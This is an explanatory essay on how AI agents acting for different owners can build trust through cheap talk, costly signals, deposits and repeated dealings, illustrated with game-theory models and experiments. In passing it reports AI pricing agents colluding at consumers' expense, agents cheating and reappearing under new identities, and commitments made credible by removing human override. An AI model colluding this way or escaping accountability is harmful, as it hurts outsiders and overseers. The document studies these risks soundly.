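# Trust and coordination among AI agents through cheap and costly signals, without human mediation

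## Signals, trust and mediation among AI agents

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions for a person or an organisation, such as placing orders, moving money or accepting terms. Many recent ones are language-model agents, which can bargain in ordinary prose because they run on the kind of large language model used in chatbots. When two agents act for different owners, each has to decide how much to rely on the other's claims, often with no person monitoring the exchange. Economists and political scientists have long studied the same problem among people, firms and states, and most of their vocabulary also applies to software.

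Such agents already meet in trade. According to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026), agents negotiate terms and close deals while companies are still deciding how much authority to give them. Loupia (2026), in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place, mais qui fixe les règles*, reports that before sending its own agents to negotiate, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has been asking law firms how they defend a client without crushing the other side.

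### Two purchasing agents

Suppose two camping-gear retailers, Alder and Birch, each give an AI purchasing agent a budget and the right to sign contracts. Alder buys its tents from a factory near Birch's office, and Birch buys from one near Alder's, so the agents agree that each will pay for an inspection of the other firm's supplier and send over the result. Either agent could skip the inspection, invent a reassuring report and keep the money, and nobody at either firm is watching.

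*When your agent negotiates against someone else's*, from the industry association MACH Alliance, describes a prototype that uses an invented but plausible case. A retailer's agent needs 100 tents, may pay up to $94 each, and must hide that limit from four supplier agents, each belonging to a different company. The cheapest supplier would go as low as $86. When the buying agent makes a mistake, the messages still verify and the audit trail is still complete, so the retailer finds out at the quarterly spending review, if at all. Security checks can establish who sent a message, but not whether the sender means it.

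A **signal** is anything Birch's agent uses to tell Alder's agent about its own intentions, knowledge or type (for example, whether it keeps bargains). The simplest signal is a message such as "I'll have the factory inspected on Tuesday". Economists call such messages **cheap talk**, which Farrell and Rabin (1996) define in *Cheap Talk* as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable messages". Farrell and Rabin reject the view that cheap talk must be worthless, because both firms may gain or lose if Alder's agent believes the message and acts on it.

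A **costly signal** is worth its cost to a trustworthy agent but not to an untrustworthy one. The textbook example is the economist Michael Spence's model of education, in which employers can infer something about a worker's ability from a degree. Crawford (2017) points out in *Modeling Strategic Communication* that the cost in Spence's model varies with ability. Expense alone does not make a signal reliable. Birch's agent might pay for an audit of its past dealings, which makes sense if it expects years of trade with Alder but is a waste if it plans to cheat once and disappear.

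A **commitment** is a step an agent takes to remove or penalise some of its own later options, so that others can rely on what it will do. Birch's agent could place a deposit that it forfeits unless a genuine inspection certificate arrives. The deposit makes Birch's character matter less, though it reveals little about it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls a commitment credible when other actors believe that whoever made it will follow through.

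The agents also have to mean the same thing by "inspected" and agree on whether 3/4 means March 4 or April 3. **Conventions** are shared, arbitrary ways of acting or speaking that each agent follows because it expects the others to.

**Trust** means relying on another agent at some risk. If Alder's agent orders tents based only on Birch's report, it trusts Birch's agent. If it also hires its own inspector, it trusts Birch's agent less, even if it sends friendly messages. Experimenters also measure trust by the risk an agent takes or the checking it forgoes.

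### The two games

The inspection bargain is a **Prisoner's Dilemma**. Suppose each firm starts with 1 unit of profit, and each inspection costs the firm paying for it 1 unit and is worth 2 to the other firm. A firm cooperates by paying for the inspection and defects by faking it. Alder's payoff comes first in each cell.

| Prisoner's Dilemma | Birch cooperates | Birch defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
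| **Alder defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Birch's agent cooperates, Alder's gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If Birch's defects, Alder's gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Alder's agent therefore does better by defecting in both cases, and so does Birch's, so both end up with 1 when both could have had 2. A situation in which each party gains by not cooperating, though all do better if all cooperate, is called a **social dilemma**. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) argues that no amount of communication would help here, because neither agent lacks information. A conditional commitment would help, because if Birch's agent can bind itself to cooperate if and only if Alder's does, Alder's agent gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting.

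Suppose a manufacturer offers the same agents a low price on a joint order of 200 tents. Each agent can either order 100 or buy separately from a wholesaler. If only one joins the order, it falls through and that agent gets nothing. The other does a little better than if both had gone to the wholesaler, because it has the wholesaler's stock to itself. This is a **Stag Hunt**, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer only if everyone stays at his post, while any of them may run off after a passing hare. The payoffs are the ones Crawford takes from the game theorist Robert Aumann.

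| Stag Hunt | Birch hunts stag (joint order) | Birch hunts hare (buys alone) |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder hunts stag (joint order)** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Alder hunts hare (buys alone)** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

An **equilibrium** is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own alone. The Prisoner's Dilemma has one, mutual defection. The Stag Hunt has two in which both agents make a definite choice. When both hunt stag, an agent that switches drops from 9 to 8, and when both hunt hare, it drops from 7 to 0. Both agents prefer the stag equilibrium, but hunting hare is safer. Let *p* be the probability that Birch's agent hunts stag. Alder's agent then earns 9*p* on average by hunting stag and 8*p* + 7(1 − *p*), or 7 + *p*, by hunting hare. Stag is better only if *p* is above 7/8, so Alder's agent has to be about 88% sure that Birch's agent will hunt stag before doing the same.

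The lone hare hunter gets 8 rather than 7, so an agent that plans to buy alone still gains if the other joins the order, and therefore has a reason to promise falsely. Aumann concluded that such promises are not credible. Farrell and Rabin found the argument forceful but suspected that talk would still help the hunters coordinate a good deal.

Equilibrium analysis identifies where play can settle, but it is a weak predictor of what strangers do when they first meet. Crawford reports that in experiments with people, most players new to a game like the Stag Hunt choose hare and a few choose stag, which matches no equilibrium. Nearly all groups that can learn from clear precedents do converge on an equilibrium.

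### One deal or many

Now suppose that the agents may meet more than once, with a probability *d* of another inspection bargain after each one, and that each agent cooperates until the other cheats and never again after that. An honest agent earns 2 every round, for an expected total of 2/(1 − *d*). An agent that cheats at the first opportunity earns 3 and then 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 3 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Being honest earns at least as much as cheating when *d* is at least 1/2. Milder rules also work, such as tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other side's last move.

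Repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, since defecting in every round remains an equilibrium. A known end date can also undo cooperation. Agents gain by cheating in the last round, so cooperating in the round before cannot secure future cooperation, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Dafoe and colleagues add that this unravelling requires each agent to know the length of the game, know that the other knows it, and so on to a sufficient depth.

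Hammond and colleagues observe that others may by default have little reason to trust AI agents, because an owner can easily create and destroy them and deploy them from anywhere. An agent that can cheat and return under a new name does not put its future dealings at risk. Unique identifiers for agents, which Hammond and colleagues discuss as a basis for reputation systems, would let future partners link an agent to its past conduct.

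### Coordination, justified trust and outsiders

Three questions run together easily. Do the agents coordinate? Is their trust justified? Is the result good for people outside the deal?

AI agents can fail to coordinate even when none has an incentive to cheat. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, on American driving rules, under which cars pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for the same model without the extra training. The specialised models failed because they lacked a shared convention. More trust between them would not have helped, since both already had the same goal of letting the emergency vehicle through.

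Agents can also coordinate successfully when their trust is unjustified. Suppose Alder's agent believes every message it receives, happens to meet an honest partner, and comes away with its 2 units. It was lucky, because it would have believed a cheat just as readily. Trust is justified when the agent has good evidence that the other will do its part, such as a record of past deals, a signal too expensive for a cheat to send, or a deposit at stake. Distrust can also be justified, as in a single Prisoner's Dilemma with no means of commitment, where the incentives give an agent good reason to expect its partner to defect, even though the two do badly together. The rate of cooperation is therefore weak evidence of whether agents' trust is well founded.

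Two agents may have good reason to trust each other and coordinate well, but at somebody else's expense. Alder's and Birch's agents could use their good relations to stop undercutting each other on the price of tents. Farrell and Rabin discuss a firm that tells its competitor, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." They warn that such talk may help the firms collude, even though each would like the other to cut output whether or not it plans to do so itself. Programs may be able to collude without such talk. Hammond and colleagues cite investigations that found that adaptive pricing software, which spread among German petrol stations from 2017, had raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors.

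Dafoe and colleagues nonetheless hypothesise that large and widespread gains in cooperative skill do more good than harm. They argue that cooperation by definition benefits those who cooperate, while harm to outsiders is a side effect that will often be smaller, and that when everyone gets better at coercion, the gains tend to cancel out. The hypothesis covers only widespread gains, so it does not apply when two sellers have agents that cooperate well and thousands of shoppers cannot organise.

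### What stands between the agents when no person does

**Human mediation** means a person passing on, interpreting, vouching for, approving or enforcing what agents say and agree to. Without it, agents may still rely on other mechanisms. An **artificial mediator** is a program or fixed rule that recommends actions to agents, or acts for those who delegate to it. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, compares it to a navigation system that picks routes for many drivers at once. Tewolde also discusses contracts that attach payments to actions and reputation systems that show an agent's past conduct to new partners. For Alder and Birch, a short escrow program that holds both deposits and releases them when both certificates arrive might be enough.

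Such a go-between can do things that direct talk cannot. Farrell and Rabin note that a mediator can ask each side for its private information and promise to reveal only part of it, depending on what the other side has said. If a buyer will pay at most $94 and a supplier will accept no less than $86, a program could announce that a deal is possible without revealing either number. No person need be involved. The distinction between human mediation and its absence is not always clear, though. A contract that software executes involves no human mediation at the moment of dealing, but one that only a court can enforce involves people at the last step.

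Hammond and colleagues observe that some commitments are credible only to the extent that no human can intervene, which gives owners a reason to delegate them to machines. Their example is the Soviet Perimeter system, or "Dead Hand", which was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch if the leadership was incapacitated. It made retaliation more certain but left little chance to call it off after a mistake. The danger is **escalation**, in which each side responds to the other with a more hostile or dangerous act. Human oversight does not always prevent mistakes either. In 2003 an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane, killing both people aboard. The operators had a minute to override the system, but they trusted it.

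### How cooperative AI took up the question

Computer scientists have worked on multi-agent systems since the 1970s, but cooperative AI got its name and programme from *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, which Dafoe and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, wrote for a workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in December 2020. They defined the field as AI research that helps people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. They distinguished its concern, "horizontal" coordination among several parties whose wishes all count, from that of alignment research, "vertical" coordination between a person and the machine that serves them. Alder's agent may be perfectly loyal to Alder and still face a Prisoner's Dilemma with Birch's agent.

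Dafoe and colleagues argued, in part, that machine learning researchers had focused on the wrong games. Chess, Go and two-player poker leave no room for cooperation, because one side's gain is the other's loss. In their citation analysis, about 10–15% of the references on multi-agent topics in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers were to work on such conflicts, compared with 2% in economics. They wanted researchers to study four capabilities instead: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments, and building institutions, from informal norms to legal systems.

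*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a February 2025 report with 44 authors for the Cooperative AI Foundation, examines how interactions among AI agents can fail. Hammond and colleagues distinguish miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to work together; conflict, where agents with different goals miss gains that both could have had; and collusion, where agents cooperate when they should not. The 2020 paper had already included collusion among the possible downsides of success. Hammond and colleagues list commitment and trust among seven factors that can lead to these failures. They note that many of the results on credible commitment and mutual transparency were still theoretical, and that agents that read one another's code had not yet been put to practical use.

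Experiments have since begun to compare remedies directly. Tewolde starts with a platform where agents from different providers buy services from one another, and where the designer may have little control over their goals. Instructing agents to be kind is of limited use there, because some may not have received the instruction or may not follow it under pressure. The designer can instead change the game by setting whether agents meet again, what they can see of each other's past, and which agreements they can make binding.

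## When free messages can be believed, in theory

Adding a free message channel to a game doesn't change the payoffs, so it helps only if the receiving agent has a reason to believe the messages. Farrell and Rabin look for that reason in the speaker's incentives. They assume that the speaker tells the truth only when it benefits her, and that the listener knows this and asks of each message, "Why would she want me to think that?"

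### Two tests of a promise

Farrell and Rabin apply two tests to a statement such as "I'll do my part". A promise is **self-committing** if, when the speaker thinks the listener believes it, the speaker does best by keeping it. It is **self-signalling** if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when it is true, and only then. Farrell and Rabin consider a promise highly credible if it passes both tests, and not credible at all if it fails the first.

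Suppose Alder's and Birch's agents want to share a shipping container, so they have to book the same carrier. Birch's agent writes, "I'm booking with carrier 2." The message is self-committing because, if Birch's agent expects Alder's agent to follow, it does best to book with carrier 2. The message is also self-signalling because, if Birch's agent were going to book elsewhere, it would be sending Alder's agent to the wrong carrier and both would lose the shared container. In Farrell and Rabin's example, two diners choose among four restaurants. The worst is at the railway station, where people who forgot to name a place would look for each other. Habit alone would lead the diners to meet there and eat badly, but they can meet at a better restaurant if one of them names it beforehand. Conventions help agents that cannot talk, but a convention that developed in other situations is seldom the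 best one for the current situation.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, "I'll pay for the inspection" fails both tests. It is not self-committing, because Birch's agent does better by cheating whatever Alder's agent does. It is not self-signalling either, because Birch's agent gains 2 units when Alder's agent cooperates, whether or not Birch's agent keeps its promise.

Talk can also fail between sincere agents. Suppose two agents prefer different carriers, but both would rather share than ship alone. "I'm booking with mine" then passes both tests for either speaker, but if both say it at once, they still haven't agreed on a carrier. *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk* (Crawford, 1998) describes a model by Joseph Farrell in which such players announce their plans over several rounds until the announcements happen to match. More rounds raise both players' expected payoffs, but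 even with unlimited rounds they miss some of the possible gains.

### Aumann's objection

The Stag Hunt over the joint tent order falls between these cases. "I will hunt stag" is self-committing, because an agent that expects its partner to hunt stag gets 9 if it does the same and 8 if it doesn't.

An agent that plans to hunt hare also gains if its partner hunts stag (8 against 7), so it would promise to hunt stag just as an honest agent would. The promise is therefore not self-signalling, and on Aumann's view it is no evidence of what the sender will do.

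Hunting stag is the better choice only if the other agent does so with a probability above 7/8, so a promise to hunt stag has to be strong evidence to change an agent's choice. Suppose Alder's agent initially thinks the other agent is equally likely to hunt stag or hare, and every stag hunter promises stag. If every hare hunter makes the same promise, the odds stay even. If only a fraction *q* of hare hunters make it, the probability that the promise is true is 1/(1 + *q*), which exceeds 7/8 only when *q* is below 1/7. More than six in seven hare hunters would have to refrain from lying, even though the lie carries no penalty and might gain them a unit of payoff.

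Aumann's argument assumes that the speaker already has a plan to conceal. Farrell replied in 1988 that much depends on whether the speaker chooses its move before or after sending the message. An agent that has not yet decided, and expects its partner to believe it, does best to promise stag and then hunt stag. A partner that reasons the same way is right to believe the promise. Both accounts are consistent, but they differ over what the two agents expect of each other, and the payoffs do not determine those expectations.

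### What people did

Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested the disagreement with 252 people in Barcelona, nearly all students. They played ten rounds for money with anonymous partners who changed at random. In the main sessions, one member of each pair, the sender, marked an intended move on a slip of paper, the other read it, and both then chose their moves. Charness used three versions of the Stag Hunt that differed in how much a player lost by hunting stag alone. The riskiest was Aumann's game with every payoff multiplied by ten. Other groups played without messages, had the sender choose a move before writing the message, or played a Prisoner's Dilemma.

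| Game and order of moves | Senders who promised to cooperate | Pairs in which both cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt, no messages | – | 16% |
| Stag Hunt, message before choice | 95% | 86% |
| Stag Hunt, choice before message | 82% | 38% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, message before choice | 79% | 2% |

When the message came first, both players hunted stag in 84%, 88% and 86% of pairs in the three versions, so the result hardly varied with the risk. In the version with Aumann's payoffs, 79 of the senders' 89 promises to hunt stag were true. That is 89%, just over the 7/8 at which believing the message becomes the better choice. In the Prisoner's Dilemma sessions, only about one in ten promises to cooperate was true, so the students did not simply feel bound by what they had written.

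When everyone knew that the sender had already chosen, two of the six groups hunted stag almost every time, two soon gave it up, and two were still mixed after ten rounds. In Charness's most cautious test, which treats each group as a single observation, these sessions differed significantly from those where the message came first, but not from those without messages. Charness suggests that the reversed order draws attention to the sender's self-interest, and adds that pure theory gives no obvious reason for order to matter. A partner usually cannot tell whether an AI agent settled its plan before or after writing its message. Experiments on language models would be needed to find out whether they keep promises as these students did.

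Small changes in the set-up also matter. Charness compares the results with those of Clark, Kay and Sefton, whose subjects played a similar game in which both players sent messages. The subjects promised stag 81% of the time and hunted it 42% of the time, compared with 19% when they could not communicate. When Charness ran a game with the same payoffs but let only one player send messages, both players hunted stag in 84% of pairs.

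Aumann's objection depends on the one unit that a hare hunter gains when its partner hunts stag. Duffy and Feltovich (2000), in *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, used a Stag Hunt without that gain, so a hare hunter had no reason to lie. Messages raised the share of pairs that made matching choices from 51% to 84%. Showing one player what the other had done against someone else in the previous round raised it to 67%. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, messages and information about past conduct worked about equally well, each raising cooperation from 22% to 40%, although they had expected past conduct to work better. The promises in that game had some effect even though they failed both of Farrell and Rabin's tests. Farrell and Rabin explain such results by saying that people often behave as if cooperating with a cooperator were a reward in itself. A designer cannot assume that a purchasing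 agent will behave the same way.

### Messages about facts

Agents also tell each other things that one of them knows and the other does not. The standard model comes from Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*. Suppose a tent factory's agent knows how many tents of a new model Alder can sell next season, and Alder's agent does not. Write that number as a share *θ* of the factory's full production run, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The factory's agent (the sender) sends a free message, and Alder's agent (the receiver) then orders a quantity *a*. Alder wants to order exactly what it can sell. The factory wants a slightly larger order, *θ* + *b*, but no more than that because it has to take back unsold stock. In the usual worked version, each side's loss is the square of its distance from its ideal:

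- Alder's payoff is −(*a* − *θ*)².
- The factory's payoff is −(*a* − *θ* − *b*)².

Both sides know the bias *b*, which is 0.1 in this example. If Alder's agent believed exact figures, a factory whose tents would sell at 0.5 would report 0.6. If the agent subtracted 0.1 from every report, the factory would add 0.2 instead. The factory can offset any discount this way, so exact reports cannot be an equilibrium.

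Vague reports can be believed. Suppose the factory's agent says only "low" or "high", meaning that *θ* lies below or above some dividing point. Alder's agent responds to each word by ordering the midpoint of the range it stands for. This arrangement holds only if a factory exactly at the dividing point is indifferent between the two orders, so its ideal order, which is *b* above the dividing point, must lie halfway between them. The upper range must then be longer than the lower one by 4*b*, which is 0.4 here. Since the two ranges add up to 1, their lengths are 0.3 and 0.7. The dividing point is therefore 0.3, and Alder's agent orders 0.15 on hearing "low" and 0.65 on hearing "high".

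Neither kind of factory now gains by lying. A factory with *θ* = 0.25 wants an order of 0.35. It gets 0.15 if it is honest, which is 0.20 too little, and 0.65 if it lies, which is 0.30 too much, so it does better by being honest. It would gain from a small exaggeration, but the available messages allow only a large one.

With more than two words, each range must again be 4*b* longer than the one below it. Three ranges with *b* = 0.1 would need lengths of *x*, *x* + 0.4 and *x* + 0.8, which add up to more than 1 even if *x* is 0. In general, *N* ranges fit only if 2*bN*(*N* − 1) is less than 1. A larger bias makes the ranges grow faster, so fewer of them fit.

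| Bias *b* | Most ranges in any equilibrium | Alder's average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | exact reports possible | 0 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.013 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 (nothing learned) | 0.083 |

At a bias of 0.2, the factory's agent can still say "low" or "high", but "low" covers only the bottom tenth of cases, so Alder's agent learns little from hearing "high". Sobel and Crawford proved that, for a much wider class of payoffs, in every equilibrium the sender reports only the range that contains the truth. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which learning algorithms, as senders in this model, also reveal less as the bias grows. It reports that language models reveal far more than any equilibrium allows.

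The factory's temptation to exaggerate hurts the factory itself. Wolitzky (2024) shows in *Lecture 4*, from a course at MIT, that with these payoffs the sender's average loss is the receiver's average error plus *b*². With *b* = 0.1, this loss is about 0.041 in the two-word equilibrium. It would be only 0.01 if the factory's agent could bind itself to report the truth. The receiver would also gain from honesty, but the two sides can't secure it with words alone.

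A conflict of interest can also make messages uninformative. If the factory always wanted the largest possible order, it would send whichever message produced one. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, states that for messages to be informative, senders who know different things must want different actions from the receiver. A seller who only wants to make a sale can sometimes meet this condition by comparing goods. In an example by Chakraborty and Harbaugh that Wolitzky presents, a seller knows how much a buyer would value each of two goods and wants only to sell one of them, no matter which. The seller cannot credibly praise both, but it can credibly say which one the buyer would value more, which raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Wolitzky doubts how robust such results are, because a seller with even a slight private preference for selling one of the goods might recommend that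 one regardless.

A second informed sender can help too. If two suppliers both know the state, Alder's agent can compare their reports and respond to any disagreement with an order that both dislike. Each supplier then does best by telling the truth if it expects the other to. Wolitzky notes that the simplest version needs an action that is bad for both senders in every state, and such an action may not exist.

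### When nobody listens

These results describe what agents could achieve, but every cheap-talk game also has a **babbling equilibrium**, in which the receiver ignores the messages. If Alder's agent orders 0.5 whatever it hears, the factory's agent has no reason to make its messages informative. If those messages are unrelated to the facts, Alder's agent is right to ignore them, so neither agent gains by changing alone. This equilibrium exists even when *b* is 0 and the two want exactly the same thing.

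There are also many equilibria that differ only in vocabulary. In Farrell and Rabin's example, a job applicant could say "swordfish" for high ability and "sauerkraut" for low, as long as the employer understood. Crawford calls this multiplicity inessential because the outcome is the same. The choice between babbling and informative talk does affect the outcome, but the methods that game theorists normally use to discard implausible equilibria do not help with it. Those methods rely on working out which kind of sender would gain most from an unexpected signal. Here every message is free, and Sobel shows that the players could use all the available messages at random without changing the outcome, so that none would be unexpected.

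Farrell and Rabin find babbling absurd among people who share a language, because someone who hears "I have high ability" may doubt it but does not treat it as noise. Farrell used this idea to build a rule that rejects an equilibrium if some group of senders could gain by truthfully identifying itself and nobody outside the group would want to make the same statement. The rule rejects too much, since no equilibrium in Crawford and Sobel's model passes it.

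A narrower rule by Chen, Kartik and Sobel does better. It rejects an equilibrium if a factory with the worst possible news, *θ* = 0, would gain by proving it. With *b* = 0.1, this factory would like an order of 0.1. Under babbling it gets 0.5, for a loss of 0.16, while proving its news would bring an order of 0 and a loss of only 0.01, so the rule rejects babbling. In the two-word equilibrium the same factory gets 0.15, for a loss of 0.0025, and would not gain by proving its news. Wolitzky explains that one way to justify the rule is to assume that higher states never produce lower messages and that there is a small chance that the sender is simply honest and the receiver simply credulous. *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (2025) proposes another criterion, which cannot single out the most informative equilibrium in this model.

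A rule that always picked the most informative equilibrium would give the wrong answer in other games. Farrell and Rabin describe a consultant who knows which of two jobs a firm needs done, and who will earn more if the firm hires them as a manager before they reveal which it is. In one equilibrium the consultant reveals the job anyway, but only because the firm takes every possible remark, including "I won't tell you", as naming one of the two.

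Theory therefore narrows the range of outcomes that free messages can produce, but it doesn't determine which one a given pair of agents will reach. That depends on how each expects the other to use and interpret words, which in turn depends on their language and experience. Crawford concludes that this makes experiments especially important.

### Repeated dealings

A promise that would not be self-committing in a single deal can become so if the agents may deal again. Suppose that after each inspection bargain, Alder and Birch have a 0.8 probability of making another. Birch's agent says, "I'll cooperate until you cheat, and never again after that." The table gives the expected totals when each agent either follows that rule or always defects.

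| Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma | Birch follows the rule | Birch always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder follows the rule** | 10, 10 | 4, 7 |
| **Alder always defects** | 7, 4 | 5, 5 |

If Alder's agent believes the announcement, its best response is to follow the rule too. Birch's agent then gets 10 by keeping its word and 7 by breaking it. Repetition has turned the Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt. Aumann's objection still applies, because an agent that plans to cheat also gets more from a trusting partner (7 rather than 5). But following the rule is now the better choice if the other agent follows it with a probability above 1/4, so a much weaker signal is enough. Farrell and Rabin similarly analyse one firm's offer to restrict output along with its competitor. They add that such an offer becomes self-signalling if the punishment leaves a firm that cheats sufficiently worse off than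 if the firms had never cooperated.

The same threat can support honest reports. Suppose the factory and Alder deal every season, sales in one season are unrelated to those in the next, and Alder's agent sees at the end of each season how many tents it could have sold. The agent believes exact reports until it catches a lie, then ignores the factory from then on. With *b* = 0.1, the factory gains at most 0.01 once from a lie and loses an average of 0.083 in every later season. It therefore does better by reporting honestly as long as the probability of another season is above about 11%.

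Often the receiver never learns the truth, or the sender never learns what the receiver did. *Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback* (Jain, 2026) shows that repetition can still help, because the receiver can count messages. If Alder's agent knows that sales are low in 30% of seasons, it can give the factory a quota of "high" reports equal to 70% of the seasons in a long block. Once the factory has used up its quota, Alder's agent treats every further "high" as "low". The factory can then no longer exaggerate how often sales are high, and it gains most by using its "high" reports in seasons when sales really will be high.

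Kuvalekar, Lipnowski and Ramos found in 2022 that, by contrast, repetition cannot make up for a sender's inability to commit in their model. Their sender also gets no feedback, but each player's move must be optimal at every point. Jain attributes the difference in results to the definition of equilibrium. Jain's definition allows small departures from the best choice, which the quota requires because, near the end of a block, Alder's agent may have to order as if sales will be low when it has good reason to think they will be high. The method therefore suits patient agents in long relationships, with a receiver that sticks to its count even when the latest message deserves belief.

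## When a cost makes a signal believable, in theory

Free messages are not credible when a dishonest agent gains by sending the same ones as an honest agent. A costly signal can be credible if only the honest agent is willing to send it. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) used this idea to explain why employers might pay educated workers more even if education did not raise their productivity.

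### Spence's condition

Write *V* for what an agent gains by being trusted and *c* for what the signal costs it. The signal separates honest agents from cheats when two things hold:

- For an honest agent, *c* is less than *V*.
- For a cheat, *c* is more than *V*.

In Spence's model, the higher wage *V* is the same for every worker, and only the cost of the signal, *c*, differs. Two purchasing agents would normally pay the same fee for the same certificate, so only a difference in *V* could separate an honest agent from a dishonest one. But *V* may well be larger for the dishonest agent.

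Suppose being trusted is worth 4 to an honest agent and 6 to a cheat, because the cheat avoids the expense of keeping its side of the bargain. Alder's agent demands a flat fee of 5 before it will deal. An honest agent would lose 1 by paying, so it refuses, while a cheat pays and comes out 1 ahead. Changing the amount doesn't help, because the fee would have to be above 6 to deter the cheat and below 4 to keep the honest agent.

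An agent can make its signal believable by posting a deposit of 7 that it loses only if it betrays its partner. A cheat would gain 6 and lose 7, while an honest agent gets its deposit back and keeps the full 4. Warranties work in much the same way, because a warranty costs the maker little if the goods seldom break. Sobel lists them among the signals that makers of high-quality goods can send.

A deposit of 7 is enough if Alder's agent detects every betrayal. If it detects only half, the deposit has to exceed 12 before the expected loss outweighs the gain of 6. False accusations also cost honest agents money. An honest agent that wrongly loses a deposit of 13 in one deal out of ten loses 1.3 per deal on average. At three deals out of ten, it loses 3.9, nearly everything it hoped to gain.

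A flat fee can screen out cheats when honest agents expect repeat deals. If an honest agent earns 4 per deal and each deal has a 0.6 probability of leading to another, being trusted is worth 4/(1 − 0.6), or 10. A cheat still gets 6 once, after which Alder's agent stops dealing with it. Any fee between 6 and 10 now attracts only honest agents.

Even then the fee is wasteful. Sobel shows that in models of this kind the cheapest separating signal is the best one for senders, but here an honest agent still spends 6 out of 10 to prove something that Alder's agent would ideally already know. Theory doesn't guarantee that the fee will be this low, either. If Alder's agent assumes that anyone who pays less than 9 is a cheat, honest agents have to pay 9.

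### Sunk costs and tied hands

Threats between states raise the same problem, since a state that would never fight can claim that it will. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways of making such a claim believable. A state **sinks costs** when it spends money it cannot recover whatever happens next, for example on mobilising troops. It **ties its hands** when it increases the penalty for backing down, for example by issuing a threat in public, so that voters will punish a leader who does not carry it out.

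Suppose a state would lose 1 by giving up an island and 2 by fighting for it. If a rival challenges the state, it gives up the island. Spending 3 on mobilisation beforehand raises those losses to 4 and 5, so the state still gives up the island. Sunk costs can persuade a rival only because a state that cares too little to fight would not normally spend the money.

Now suppose the state instead creates a penalty of 3 for backing down. Giving up the island would cost the state 4 and fighting would still cost 2, so it will fight. The threat is now credible, and it costs nothing if the rival stays away. But if the rival challenges anyway, the two fight a war that the state would otherwise have avoided by conceding.

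In Fearon's models, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war than sinking costs does. They also never bluff with either kind of signal. Fearon treats the absence of bluffing as a puzzle, because the reasoning that rules it out in the models does not seem to apply in every real crisis.

Fearon's two kinds of signal differ in when the signaller pays and in whether the payment depends on what it does later. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, points out that this leaves two other combinations. A state can commit to paying in instalments regardless of what happens, as when it has to maintain a foreign base. It can also pay now and recover the cost by following through, which Quek calls a reducible cost. The deposit in the tent trade is a reducible cost. An honest agent can always recover it by keeping its promise, whereas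 a state that pays in advance for a war recovers nothing if its threat succeeds and there is no war.

Quek tested all four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults. Participants read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z left a disputed territory, then rated from 0 to 6 how likely X was to carry out the threat. Each participant saw one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale.

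| Kind of cost | Rating at cost 0 | Rating at cost 2 | Rating at cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalments | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Of the small costs, only the reducible one made a threat more believable. The rows are hard to compare, because ratings of a threat that cost nothing ranged from 3.11 to 4.45 depending on how Quek worded it. The readers also had nothing at stake. In Quek's earlier experiments, where players had money at stake, the more resolved players sank costs more often, but their opponents were no more likely to give way. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon surveyed members of the Israeli parliament, whose judgements of resolve did respond to both of Fearon's signals.

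### Reassurance

An agent may instead want to show that it is harmless. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) finds that it can do so if trustworthy actors are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) presents Kydd's model as two deals in a row. Trustworthy players have Stag Hunt payoffs, untrustworthy players have Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, and neither player knows which kind the other is.

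| Player's own payoff | Both cooperate | Only the other cooperates | Only this player cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy** | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| **Untrustworthy** | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |

Trustworthy and untrustworthy players both lose 1 if they cooperate and their partner does not. But an untrustworthy player also gives up the chance to exploit its partner, so cooperating costs it more.

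Suppose the first deal is *s* times the size of the second, and each player thinks there is a 1/3 probability that the other is trustworthy. Reassurance works if trustworthy players cooperate in the first deal and untrustworthy ones defect, so that two players who both cooperated can safely cooperate again.

- **A trustworthy player** that cooperates in the first deal gains 2*s* a third of the time and loses *s* two-thirds of the time, which averages zero. It then earns an average of 2/3 in the second deal. If it defects, it earns an average of *s*/3 and nothing later. It therefore cooperates if *s* is below 2.
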